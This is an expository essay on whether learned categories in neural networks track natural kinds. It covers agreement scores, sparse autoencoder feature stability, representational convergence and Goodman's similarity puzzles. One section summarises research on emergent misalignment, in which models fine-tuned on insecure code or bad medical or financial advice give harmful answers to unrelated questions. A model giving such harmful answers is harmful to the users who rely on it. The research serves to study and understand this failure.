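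Atanov and colleagues used 45,000 images from CIFAR-10 for training and 5,000 for comparison. They made 20 random labellings, and 20 "human" ones by dividing the ten classes into two sets of five. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly in every case. The random labellings scored close to 0.5, while the human ones scored around 0.85. There was also a clear difference in scores with two other network designs, and with pairs of networks that had the same starting weights but saw the images in a different order.

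The score doesn't require anyone to know the right answers for the new images, but it has a mathematical relation to accuracy:

AS ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

If two networks average 90% accuracy on new images, they must agree on at least 80% of them. But high agreement doesn't imply high accuracy, since both networks can give the same wrong answers.

A high score also doesn't show that a category is natural. The researchers made the human labellings by choosing sets of five classes at random from the original ten, so one set might contain aeroplanes, cats, frogs, horses and trucks. Few people would call that mixture natural, even if each class in it is. The networks could agree about the mixture because they could recognise the classes in it.

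### Backgrounds and green pixels

Atanov and colleagues then searched for other labellings that would score highly. One network assigns labels to the images, two others learn those labels, and a program adjusts the first network to increase the agreement between the other two. The method also rewards differences between labellings to avoid finding the same one repeatedly.

They found 32 high-scoring labellings that were almost unrelated to one another. Pairs of them matched on 51% of images on average. The lowest possible figure is 50%, because the names of the two labels can be swapped if a pair matches on fewer than half the images. Most of the human labellings were not close to any of the 32.

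Some of the new labellings seem to depend on colour, such as one that separates images with blue sky or water from images with a lot of orange. Another seems to follow the background rather than the object. These groupings aren't wholly arbitrary, since someone who sees a blue background can guess that the photograph is more likely to show a ship than a frog. Other labellings have no pattern that a person can easily see.

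A category that didn't come from a search can also score well. When the researchers used the output of an untrained network with random weights as labels, the score was again about 0.85. A likely reason is that a network can easily learn to imitate another of the same design.

The clearest counterexample is a category the researchers made up, which contains every image whose green value at one fixed pixel is above a threshold. Its agreement score was about 0.98, higher than for the human labellings, and networks classified 96% of new images correctly. The networks were using that pixel, because accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced all the other pixels with noise but fell to 50% when they randomised only that one.

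Like "heavier than 5 kg", this category is easy to detect but reveals very little else about its members. The agreement score measures whether a network of a certain design can find a repeatable rule. A natural category must also support further predictions, and the score doesn't test whether it does.

The score also depends on the network's design. Atanov and colleagues compared a network built for images with a simpler one that has no special way of handling them. The two designs' scores had a correlation of 0.8 across the human labellings, but this dropped to 0.17 when the comparison also included labellings discovered with the first design. Because the score changes this much with the network, it can't be a measure of the world's divisions alone.

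### A laboratory version of grue

A network trained on photographs of the emeralds examined so far would get the same labels for "green" as for "grue". The agreement score depends only on the training labels, so it would be the same for both.

Atanov and colleagues built a version of this puzzle that doesn't require waiting for a future date. They took a human labelling and a discovered one, trained networks only on images where the two agreed, and then tested the networks on images where they differed. The training data supported both labellings equally, so the networks' answers on the test images showed which one they had learned.

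In general it was the one with the higher agreement score. When the scores were similar, the networks' answers followed neither category, though separately trained networks still mostly agreed with each other. The same method could ruin a network's performance on ordinary tasks:

| Task | Accuracy with a random split | Accuracy with the misleading split |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes in CIFAR-10 | 78% | 41% |
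| Blond hair in photographs of faces | 94% | 42% |
| Classes in ImageNet, a much larger collection | 59% | 29% |

For the faces and ImageNet, an untrained network generated the competing category. So a network can learn a category that nobody would name instead of "blond", even though both fit the training data.

The experiment shows that when two categories fit the same data, a learner's own tendencies can reliably determine which one it learns, but not that it learns the more natural one.

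### Teaching invented words

The human labellings in CIFAR-10 combined several classes, but Atanov and colleagues didn't vary how similar those classes were. On a larger set of images with many similar classes, such labellings scored below 0.65, while discovered ones scored over 0.8. They suspect this is because some of the human labellings gave very similar classes opposite labels.

In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) studied this kind of combination directly by teaching invented words to artificial agents. The agents were simple programs that shared a vision network, which had already learned from many images and didn't change during the experiment. The network turned each photograph into a point in a feature space. An agent saw five photographs for each of three words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy", and then had to choose the right word for new photographs.

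| What each word covered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One ordinary category | 94% |
| Two similar categories | 85% |
| Two moderately different categories | 65% |
| Two very different categories | 53% |

These figures are for an agent that averaged the five points for each word and picked the word with the nearest average. Agents that remembered every example did just as badly, so averaging can't be the main reason for the poor results, even though the average for a word that covers frogs and ships might lie between the two groups, where there are few images.

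Another reason may be competition between words. Mistaking a cat for a dog does no harm if "slithy" covers both, but it produces a wrong answer if they fall under different words. Even so, agents could learn the unlikely combinations to some extent. Vera describes the lowest figure as approaching chance, but chance was 33%.

Another experiment separated visual resemblance from relatedness in meaning. Vera took pairs from 100 image classes and measured how far apart they were in the vision network's feature space and in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The two distances had a correlation of only 0.155, so many pairs were close on one and far apart on the other. Each combined category now competed with two single, unrelated categories.

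| | Similar in meaning | Different in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Visually similar** | 88% | 88% |
| **Visually different** | 82% | 82% |

After controlling for distance in meaning, visual distance explained about a quarter of the remaining variation in accuracy, but distance in meaning explained almost none after controlling for visual distance.

Ease of learning depends on which things are close together in the learner's feature space. A word for both thylacines and dogs should be easy to learn from photographs because the animals look alike, even though they are only distantly related. Ease of learning is a good guide to naturalness only if the feature space includes the measurements that matter, and a photograph doesn't show ancestry.

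The results from Vera's agents also show that agreement between detectors may prove little. The agents learned words for ordinary categories from different photographs, and without communicating they agreed unanimously on 93% of new images. Letting them learn from one another raised this to 98%. They agreed so well because they shared a vision network, so if that network had misplaced an animal, all the agents would probably have made the same mistake.

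### Categories that nobody labels

In these experiments, the training data specified which things belonged together. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a network that learns categories without being given them. It receives the name of an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict the item's features, such as flying. The network is simple enough for the researchers to calculate exactly what it learns and when.

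It learns a series of distinctions, such as animals versus plants and then birds versus fish. Each one contributes a certain amount to the prediction that item i has feature m:

contribution = u × s × v

Here v is the item's position along the distinction, u is how strongly the feature goes with that distinction, and s is the distinction's strength across the whole dataset. Saxe and colleagues define an item's *typicality* as v and a category's *coherence* as s. A sparrow and a penguin can have different values of v on the distinction between birds and fish, but s is the same for both.

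Match and something close to naturalness are therefore separate factors in a single equation. The output alone doesn't distinguish a typical item in a weak category (s = 1, v = 0.8) from an atypical item in a strong one (s = 4, v = 0.2), because both contribute 0.8 for a feature with u = 1.

The network learns strong distinctions first. The time it takes to learn a distinction of strength s is roughly proportional to 1/s, apart from a factor that changes slowly, so doubling the strength nearly halves the time. This explains why the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. A network with only one layer of weights learns all distinctions at about the same time, so the order depends on both the data and the network's design.

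Some categories are too weak for the network to find at all. Suppose that the data contain N items and F features, and that a category has n of those items and f of those features. A member has each of the category's features with probability p, and all other combinations of item and feature occur with probability q. Then

coherence = (p − q)² / [q(1 − q)] × nf / √(NF)

The network can find a category only if its coherence is above 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, a category of 40 items that share 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network finds it. A category of 30 items that share 30 features has a coherence of only 0.71, which is too low.

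Saxe and colleagues contrast "dogs" with "things that are red and cannot swim". The second category has an exact definition, but its members needn't share anything beyond the two defining features. If 40 items shared two features, the coherence would be only 0.25, even with p = 1.

The formula needs no labels or ratings of how well anything fits. Like category utility, though, it depends on which features the data include. It also describes a simple network and artificial data, and larger networks can learn much more complicated rules. Still, it suggests why random labels are easy to learn but useless for finding natural categories: when someone supplies the labels, the members of a category don't need to share a set of features.

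### Harmful advice in one field or in all

Language models sometimes learn a broader category than their training data require. Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Training on bad medical advice can have the same effect, even though the medical examples fit "give harmful medical advice" as well as they fit "give harmful advice".

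Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why models tend to learn the general version. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and harmful answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice from other fields didn't confine the problem to medicine. The researchers could confine it only by penalising any change in how the model answered non-medical questions. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no harmful answers to the general questions.

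They then compared the general and narrow versions. The general one fitted the medical training data better with a smaller change to the model's weights, which they call greater *efficiency*. It was also more *stable*, meaning its fit worsened more slowly as they added random noise to the weight changes. When they removed the penalty and continued training the narrow version, it became the general one.

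The comparison is interesting because it doesn't depend on how confidently the model gives any particular answer. It suggests that "harmful" is a more natural category for the model than "harmful if the subject is medicine", as it might be for people. But the narrow rule may be harder to learn just because it has an extra condition, whatever that condition is.

Training typically penalises a model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gives to the answer in the training data. Suppose the general version gives every bad medical answer a probability of 0.9, for an average penalty of 0.105. The narrow version gives 0.95 for 95% of questions, but fails to recognise the other 5% as medical and gives only 0.1 for them. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.9075, but its average penalty is 0.164, because the penalty for the rare mistakes is so large. Training would therefore favour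 the general version whether or not harmful answers have anything else in common.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) questioned how robust the effect is. They trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice and reproduced emergent misalignment. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove it, after which further risky training had little effect. But the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, risky training could make the model harmful again.

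They conclude that the effect is brittle and depends on superficial properties of the data. They tested one model, mainly on one dataset, and didn't repeat the comparison between general and narrow versions. Their results therefore don't undermine the measurements of efficiency and stability, but they are a reason to check whether those measurements also depend on something like answer length.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, give a more direct reason to doubt that models learn one general category of harm. They found that the further a test question was from the training data in the original model's feature space, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, but it is probably weaker for single questions, because they averaged the answers in groups of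 up to 20 questions. For some training data, the nearer questions were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the correlation.

Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful data developed nearly the same internal direction for harmful behaviour. Li and colleagues later confirmed this for similar kinds of data. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But the similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

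A model trained on bad medical advice gave harmful answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction for bad medical advice from the model's internal activity reduced this to 1.3%, while removing the direction for insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

These findings fit Vera's results, in which learning depended on distance in a feature space. They are compatible with the general version being easier to learn than the narrow one. But "general" may mean a region that fades with distance from the training examples, rather than a single category covering every kind of harm.

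### Human categories without human typicality

Language models also acquire everyday categories, such as birds and furniture, from ordinary text. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models on 1,049 items from 34 categories, using ratings collected in the 1970s by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They measured separately whether a model groups the items and whether it arranges the members of each group as people do.

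A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which makes it a point in a feature space. Shani and colleagues used k-means, the clustering method that Margot and colleagues applied to planets, to divide the items into as many groups as there were human categories. They compared the results using *adjusted mutual information*. This measures how much knowing an item's group reveals about its human category, with a correction for luck:

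AMI = (shared information − amount expected by chance) / (maximum possible − amount expected by chance)

Random groups would score 0, and identical groups score 1. If the groups share 3 bits, chance would give 1 bit, and the maximum is 5 bits, the score is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

The models averaged about 0.45 using representations of words without context. Using each model's best internal layer raised the average to about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and did at least as well as models a hundred times its size. So the groups resembled human categories much more than chance would explain, but were far from identical to them.

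To test typicality, the researchers measured how close each item was to the name of its category. For "robin" and "bird", for example, they took the cosine of the angle between the model's lists of numbers for the two words, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and human ratings, which is 1 if the items are in the same order in both. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, while BERT did comparatively well with 0.38.

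The two results can occur together because items can be grouped correctly without being ranked correctly within the group. If robins and penguins are both much closer to other birds than to furniture, a clustering method will put them together, regardless of which is closer to the word "bird". So good grouping doesn't guarantee human-like match scores, and the layers that were best at grouping tended to be worse at typicality.

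However, the closeness of two words is only one of the match scores a language model could provide. "Robin" and "bird" may appear in different kinds of sentence for reasons unrelated to typicality. The researchers didn't ask the models to rate how good an example of a bird a robin is, and a model might answer much as people do. The researchers also had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5, because the method needs access to internal representations.

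The grouping score does not measure naturalness either. It uses human categories as the right answer, so a model gets as much credit for reproducing "furniture" as for reproducing "bird". A model that learned from human writing could group things as people do even where people's categories match no division in the world. To find out whether models learn natural categories better, researchers would have to compare their scores for categories whose naturalness had been established independently.

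Shani and colleagues also claim that models organise concepts more efficiently than people do. Their score for a grouping is the information needed to specify each item's group plus the average squared distance between items and the centre of their group. Lower scores are better, and the models' groups scored lower than the human categories. But the researchers measured the distances in the models' own feature spaces, and k-means, which formed the models' groups, works by making those distances small. The human categories would probably have scored worse even if people organised their concepts just as efficiently in a space of their own.

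## Does a strongly active feature in a network stand for a natural concept?

Shani and colleagues compared language models with people by looking at where whole words lie in a feature space. Researchers also search inside networks for a single part that responds to a concept. In *Neural Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky describes what such a part would do.

He imagines two kinds of object on a conveyor belt. Bleggs are typically blue, egg-shaped and furry, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are typically red, cube-shaped and smooth, don't glow and contain palladium. One network predicts an object's unknown properties by connecting every property directly to every other. Another connects each property only to a central unit, which adds up the evidence that the object is a blegg and uses the total to predict the unknown properties.

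In a simple version of the network, a blegg-like property counts as +1 and a rube-like one as −1. Yudkowsky gives the example of a furry, egg-shaped, reddish-purple object, whose colour he scores at −2/3. The central unit's total is 1 + 1 − 2/3, or about 1.33, so the network predicts that the object glows and contains vanadium.

That total is a match score. In a factory where colour, shape, texture, glow and metal varied independently and half of all objects contained vanadium, the same object would still score 1.33, but the prediction about vanadium would be right only half the time.

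Where the properties do go together, a network with a central unit needs far fewer connections. Linking 100 properties in pairs takes 4,950 connections, while linking each to a central unit takes 100. However, the network with a central unit can't store some exceptions. If red objects never glow, even when they are bleggs in every other way, the first network can store this in the connection between colour and glow, which the second lacks. Yudkowsky thinks this rarely matters, because one seldom meets an animal halfway between a cat and a dog.

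### How a sparse autoencoder works

Nobody builds a blegg unit into a language model, and the units that training produces often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that breaks down the internal states of the first. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record its internal state at one point in the network. Each state x is a list of numbers.
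2. Calculate an activation for each of a much larger number of *features*, and set nearly all of these activations to zero. One common version, called TopK, keeps only the k largest.
3. Multiply each remaining activation f by a list of numbers d that belongs to that feature, called its *direction*, and add the results to a constant b:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

4. Adjust the directions, and the rule for calculating activations, until the sums come close to the recorded states.

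The full set of directions is called a *dictionary*. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, Lim, Dasari and colleagues used dictionaries of 8,192 features to describe states of 512 numbers.

A feature's activation on one state doesn't show whether its direction belongs in the dictionary, because that depends on all the other states. For example, the two-number state (3, 4) can be written as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which takes two features, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which takes one. If the model's other states are (6, 8), (1.5, 2) and so on, the direction (0.6, 0.8) describes every one of them with a single feature, and training will favour it. If the states are scattered evenly in all directions, (0.6, 0.8) is no better than any other direction, but (3, 4) still has an activation of 5 on it.

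### A good description is not enough

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, show how this can go wrong. They define a concept as a set of examples, so the set of inputs that activates a feature is itself a concept, and the feature detects that concept perfectly. In their illustration, a search for a feature that covers tigers finds one, but the full set of inputs that activates it also includes cars. "Tiger" is therefore the wrong name for the feature, even though it is correct for the feature to activate strongly on a tiger.

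Plausible names for features are also easy to find. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) note in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features can get convincing descriptions even when the underlying language model has random weights and has learned nothing.

### Do the same features come back?

Finding the same direction again when repeating the analysis would be better evidence that it stands for a natural concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same texts in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of their features for a small language model with a dictionary of about 33,000 features,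 and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000.

Some features that did not reappear in the second run still looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature would be active. The feature matched to it in the second run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

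Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model, and worked out how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Many returned in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group returned in almost none. Descriptions of the unstable features mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable ones. Removing unstable features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

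Strong activation is some evidence that a feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features reached very high activations more often. Lim and colleagues found that they could tell a stable feature from an unstable one about 78% of the time using only its average activation, compared with 50% for guessing. But that average is taken over more than a million pieces of text, and a strong activation on one of them is much weaker evidence. The closeness of a feature's direction to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary was a slightly better predictor, at 82%. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be the stable ones, but found that features with close neighbours were more likely to be stable.

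Their results also show how much stability depends on the analysis settings. When the autoencoder kept 64 features active at a time, 64% of the features reappeared in both other runs. With 128 active, 56% did, and with 256, only 3% did. The language model and the texts were the same throughout, so these percentages can't measure the model's concepts alone.

A feature from one run may also be missing from another even though both capture the same thing. Any two lines that cross on a sheet of paper can serve as axes for the whole sheet, so two runs could use different pairs and describe it equally well. On a larger scale, Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that unstable features from different runs rarely matched one another but together covered much the same part of the space.

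### Features that miss their own cases

As dictionaries get larger, broad features often split into narrower ones, and a broad feature can stop responding to some of its own cases. Researchers call this *absorption*. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may be inactive on "lion" if the dictionary also has a feature for that word. "Lion" fully fits the category, so zero activation is a wrong measure of how well the word fits, and it isn't evidence about how natural the category is.

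In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found a milder form in networks that process images. Even when a broad feature was active, it tended to activate more weakly the more strongly a narrower feature did. Most of the methods they compared produced hierarchies only about two levels deep.

Some groupings were odd too. One feature for birds also covered angels, probably because of their wings. Another covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. The network, CLIP, had learned from captioned pictures, and English uses "pool" for both swimming and billiards.

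In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether a concept corresponds to a set of features instead of a single one. They repeated Shani and colleagues' comparison, but measured the similarity of two words by how many active features they shared. This measure recovered human categories no better than the model's raw states did, and for most categories it barely correlated with human typicality ratings.

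The researchers then added adjectives to nouns, as in "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the adjective should add features without removing any. Instead, this switched off some of the features that had been active on the noun. Large enough autoencoders did pass this test on artificial data built from known features. These results suggest that the states of real language models are not simple sums of separate concepts, or that the autoencoders haven't found the right concepts.

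### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that dictionaries would vary in many of these ways even if a fixed set of true features existed. They assume that every state of a model is a sum of directions from one list, that no text needs more than K of them, and that the state alone is enough to work out which ones. They call the features on this list *atomic*.

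They prove that if texts combine these features freely enough, no other dictionary can describe every state exactly with fewer than K features per text. A dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least 2K of them for some text.

They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. She could save effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree", but to describe a tree on its own, she would have to say "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Her vocabulary would be the same size as if she had chosen "tree" and "sidewalk", and she would need two words instead of one to describe a lone tree.

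This result shows that atomic features would be special if they existed, but not that they exist. It also doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that use K or more features per text.

Real dictionaries are usually too small to hold every feature, and they come from a limited sample of texts. The theory's *recovery principle* deals with this. Let p be the share of texts in which an atomic feature occurs, and let T(m) be the total of these shares for all features outside the m most common. A well-trained dictionary of size m contains a close match for the feature whenever

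p ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. If C were 5 and T(m) were 0.01, the dictionary would recover every feature that occurs in at least 5% of texts. A larger dictionary with T(m) = 0.001 would recover those in at least 0.5%. Common features should therefore appear in small dictionaries and remain in larger ones.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, one from Google and one from Nvidia. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 features to 131,072. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the overlap was never more than 15% and typically about 1%.

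The theory also predicts that broad features which disappear as dictionaries grow should eventually return. If a dictionary has room for only one feature about pets, the best choice is one that responds to all of them. With room for two, the best choices are "pet dog" and "pet cat", and no single feature responds to every pet. With room for three, the dictionary can hold "pet", "dog" and "cat".

Something similar happened with words that begin with "a". In a dictionary of 512 features, a single feature responded to 96% of the words that begin with "ab". The corresponding feature responded to only 24% of them at 2,048 features, but to 95% at 131,072. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features at once as the largest, so splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on how many features can be active at once.

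These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure was for a very large dictionary, where many features are rare, and the recovery principle guarantees only that common features are recovered. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones.

The test is also lenient, because Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, the threshold that Paulo and Belrose had used. A direction halfway between two unrelated features has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so "sidewalktree" in a small dictionary would count as a match for "tree" in a large one. A real mixture, found in a dictionary of 4,096 features, responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, all three of which had separate features in the largest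 dictionary. Some of the 70% may therefore persist only in part.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

If atomic features exist, different models might share them. Peng and colleagues compared the largest dictionaries for their two models and found about 11,000 matching features, or 8%, including features for trade tariffs and for milkvetches, a group of plants. The researchers suggest that as models get larger, they may learn more of a shared set of "platonic atoms".

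*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason it gives is that fewer ways of representing the world work for many tasks than for a few, so more capable networks have less room to differ.

They also describe an idealised learner that places two observations a and b close together if they occur together more often than chance would predict:

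similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If pictures and texts recorded the same events without losing information, this formula would give the same similarities for both. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the argument holds only roughly. But when Huh and colleagues worked out the similarities between colours from photographs and from language, the two arrangements looked much alike.

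To test the hypothesis more broadly, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image network placed nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption, then measured how much the two sets overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the score reached only 0.16, where 1 would be complete overlap.

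In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with far more pictures. For one pair of networks, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbours in both networks because the collection contains nothing closer. In a large one, its nearest neighbours in the image network can be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model are captions about the same model of car. Agreement held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently, much as Shani and colleagues found when they compared language models with people.

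Chance can also make networks look alike. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, and measured similarity again. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of the items still gave positive scores, and wider networks scored higher. Searching more layers for the best match raised the scores further. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for these effects, the evidence of convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared, but each item still had similar neighbours across networks.

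Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that these studies test for different things, since two networks can give an item the same nearest neighbours but at different distances. They also found that the correction for searching through layers can remove a trend, and that part of the drop with larger collections occurs because ten neighbours then cover a much smaller region. They regard convergence in overall arrangement as an open question.

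### A division in the world or a shared habit?

Peng and colleagues tested their dictionaries on hierarchies of biological species, places, and the opening letters of words. The two largest sizes did best on all three. Many theories count species as natural kinds, but the words that begin with "ab" have little in common except their spelling. A feature for them still helps a language model predict "an" instead of "a" before the word, though it carries no information about the things the words name. Whether a feature persists therefore seems to depend on how common it is in the data, and an arbitrary category can be common. The agreement score had a similar weakness, since agreement between networks was very high for a category that depended on one green pixel.

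Repeating an analysis also rules out only the causes that the researchers vary. A feature that returns with a new seed isn't an accident of the old one, but it may still depend on the language model. Peng and colleagues changed the texts they used to train a dictionary but kept the same language model. The matches between the Google and Nvidia models are better evidence here, but both models learned from human writing.

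A network's design can produce similarity too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had a similarity of 0.864, while trained ones had 0.612. It used one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the result may reflect the measure more than the models. It still shows that a high score needn't come from anything the models have learned about the world.

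Shared habits of language are another possible cause. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of four models reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms. We would expect this if the models mostly reflected which words people use together.

Some evidence is harder to explain in these ways. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that image networks that did better on new images were more similar to one another and to the human visual cortex. Brains don't share the networks' design and didn't learn from the same photographs. The two may still resemble each other because they face similar tasks, such as recognising objects, and a different task might call for different categories.

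*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks share a structure but finds no good reason to infer that the world fundamentally has this structure. The inference is weakest for language models. A feature for orcs would probably appear with every seed, in every large enough dictionary and in every model trained on enough fantasy novels, because people write about orcs in much the same way.

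One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the central unit might correspond to something real after all, such as which of two physical processes made the object. To test this, someone would have to find out where the bleggs come from. If a feature groups animals, biologists can similarly check whether the animals share ancestors, but that evidence comes from the animals, not from the network.

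## Does measuring fit or naturalness already presuppose the other?

A biologist who checks whether a group of animals share ancestors has already decided that ancestry matters. Every measurement so far, whether of how well a thing fits a concept or of how natural a category is, has involved a similar choice. A critic could argue from this that the two quantities aren't separate. Perhaps nobody can score fit without assuming that some properties are more natural than others, or perhaps nobody can score naturalness without relying on a detector.

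### Every pair shares the same number of properties

People often explain fit by similarity: a Chihuahua fits "dog" to the extent that it resembles a typical dog. Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, a French translation of his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", argues that we learn nothing from hearing that two things are similar unless we know in what respect. At an airport, a passer-by may compare suitcases by shape and colour, but the pilot cares about their weight and the owners about their destination.

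An obvious response is to count the properties that two things share. Suppose that every possible grouping of things counts as a property. Three objects, A, B and C, have eight possible groupings: none of them, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC and ABC. Each pair of objects shares two of these properties. A and B, for example, share AB and ABC.

The same is true for any number of objects. There are 2ⁿ ways to group n objects, because each one is either in or out. Two particular objects are together in 2ⁿ⁻² groupings, because once both are in, only the other n − 2 can vary. With ten objects there are 1,024 groupings, and every pair shares 256 of them, so two robins have exactly as many properties in common as a robin and a brick.

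The physicist Satosi Watanabe called a version of this result the *theorem of the ugly duckling*. If every property counts equally, the duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Starting from a short list of features doesn't avoid the problem if we also count every property we can define from those features. Suppose three animals have the records 111, 110 and 000. The first two differ on one feature, while the first and third differ on all three. But we can combine features into new ones, such as "has exactly one of the first two". There are eight possible records, so 2⁸, or 256, yes-or-no properties depend only on these features. Any two animals with different records differ on exactly 128 of those properties.

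To break the tie, some properties must count for more than others. If the grouping AB is worth five points and every other grouping one, A and B share six points and the other pairs share two. Lewis thought that sharing natural properties makes things similar, so his ranking of properties could supply the weights. A critic can therefore conclude that fit presupposes naturalness.

### Do the weights have to be natural?

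Goodman gives an example in which the weights come instead from what a person needs at the moment. Two glasses hold a colourless liquid and a third holds a bright red one, so the first two seem more alike. But the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with vegetable dye. To someone who is thirsty, the first and third are more alike.

A detector for the arbitrary category "round and green" gives all its weight to shape and colour. The ugly duckling theorem therefore shows that scoring fit by similarity requires choosing which properties count, but it doesn't show that the choice must follow divisions in the world.

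Some detectors don't use similarity. A scale can pick out objects heavier than 5 kg without comparing them to a typical heavy object. Goodman notes that similarity becomes unnecessary once we name the respect in which two things are similar, because "similar in being red" just means that both are red.

Similarity is also difficult to calculate from naturalness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the simple method of adding up the naturalness of every property that one of two things has and the other lacks. Take three triangles whose sides are 1, 1 and 1 metres; 1, 1 and 1.01 metres; and 1, 1 and 1.1 metres. Being equilateral is a highly natural property, and only the first triangle has it. The method may therefore count the first two triangles as less alike than the second and third, although the first two are almost the same shape.

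We also can't recover naturalness from similarity. Dorr and Hawthorne imagine that there are only n complete descriptions a thing could have. Recording how similar each pair of descriptions is takes n(n − 1)/2 numbers, but scoring the naturalness of every property takes 2ⁿ. With ten descriptions, that is 45 numbers against 1,024. Unless similarity depends on naturalness in a very odd way, many different sets of naturalness scores would produce the same similarities.

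Even correct judgments about which pairs of things are similar can mislead us about whether a whole group shares a quality. In 1928 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed that a quality corresponds to a largest possible group in which any two members are similar. Goodman replies with three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair has a colour in common, but no colour is on all three.

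### Plus or quus?

A match score must also be for a particular concept, and naturalness may help determine which one. The child whose sums have all come to less than 57 has given answers that fit both "plus" and "quus". She is then asked for 30 plus 40 and says 70. Her answer is right if she means addition by "plus", but wrong if she means quus, because the answer should then be 5.

In a 1982 book, Kripke asked what makes it true that she means one rather than the other. The fact that she would say 70 isn't enough, because people are also inclined to make mistakes, and we can't tell which of her answers are mistakes until we know what she means.

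The same question arises for machines. Suppose a network gives high scores to photographs of both dogs and thylacines. Its scores for thylacines are errors if it is a detector for "dog" but correct if it is a detector for "dog-shaped animal".

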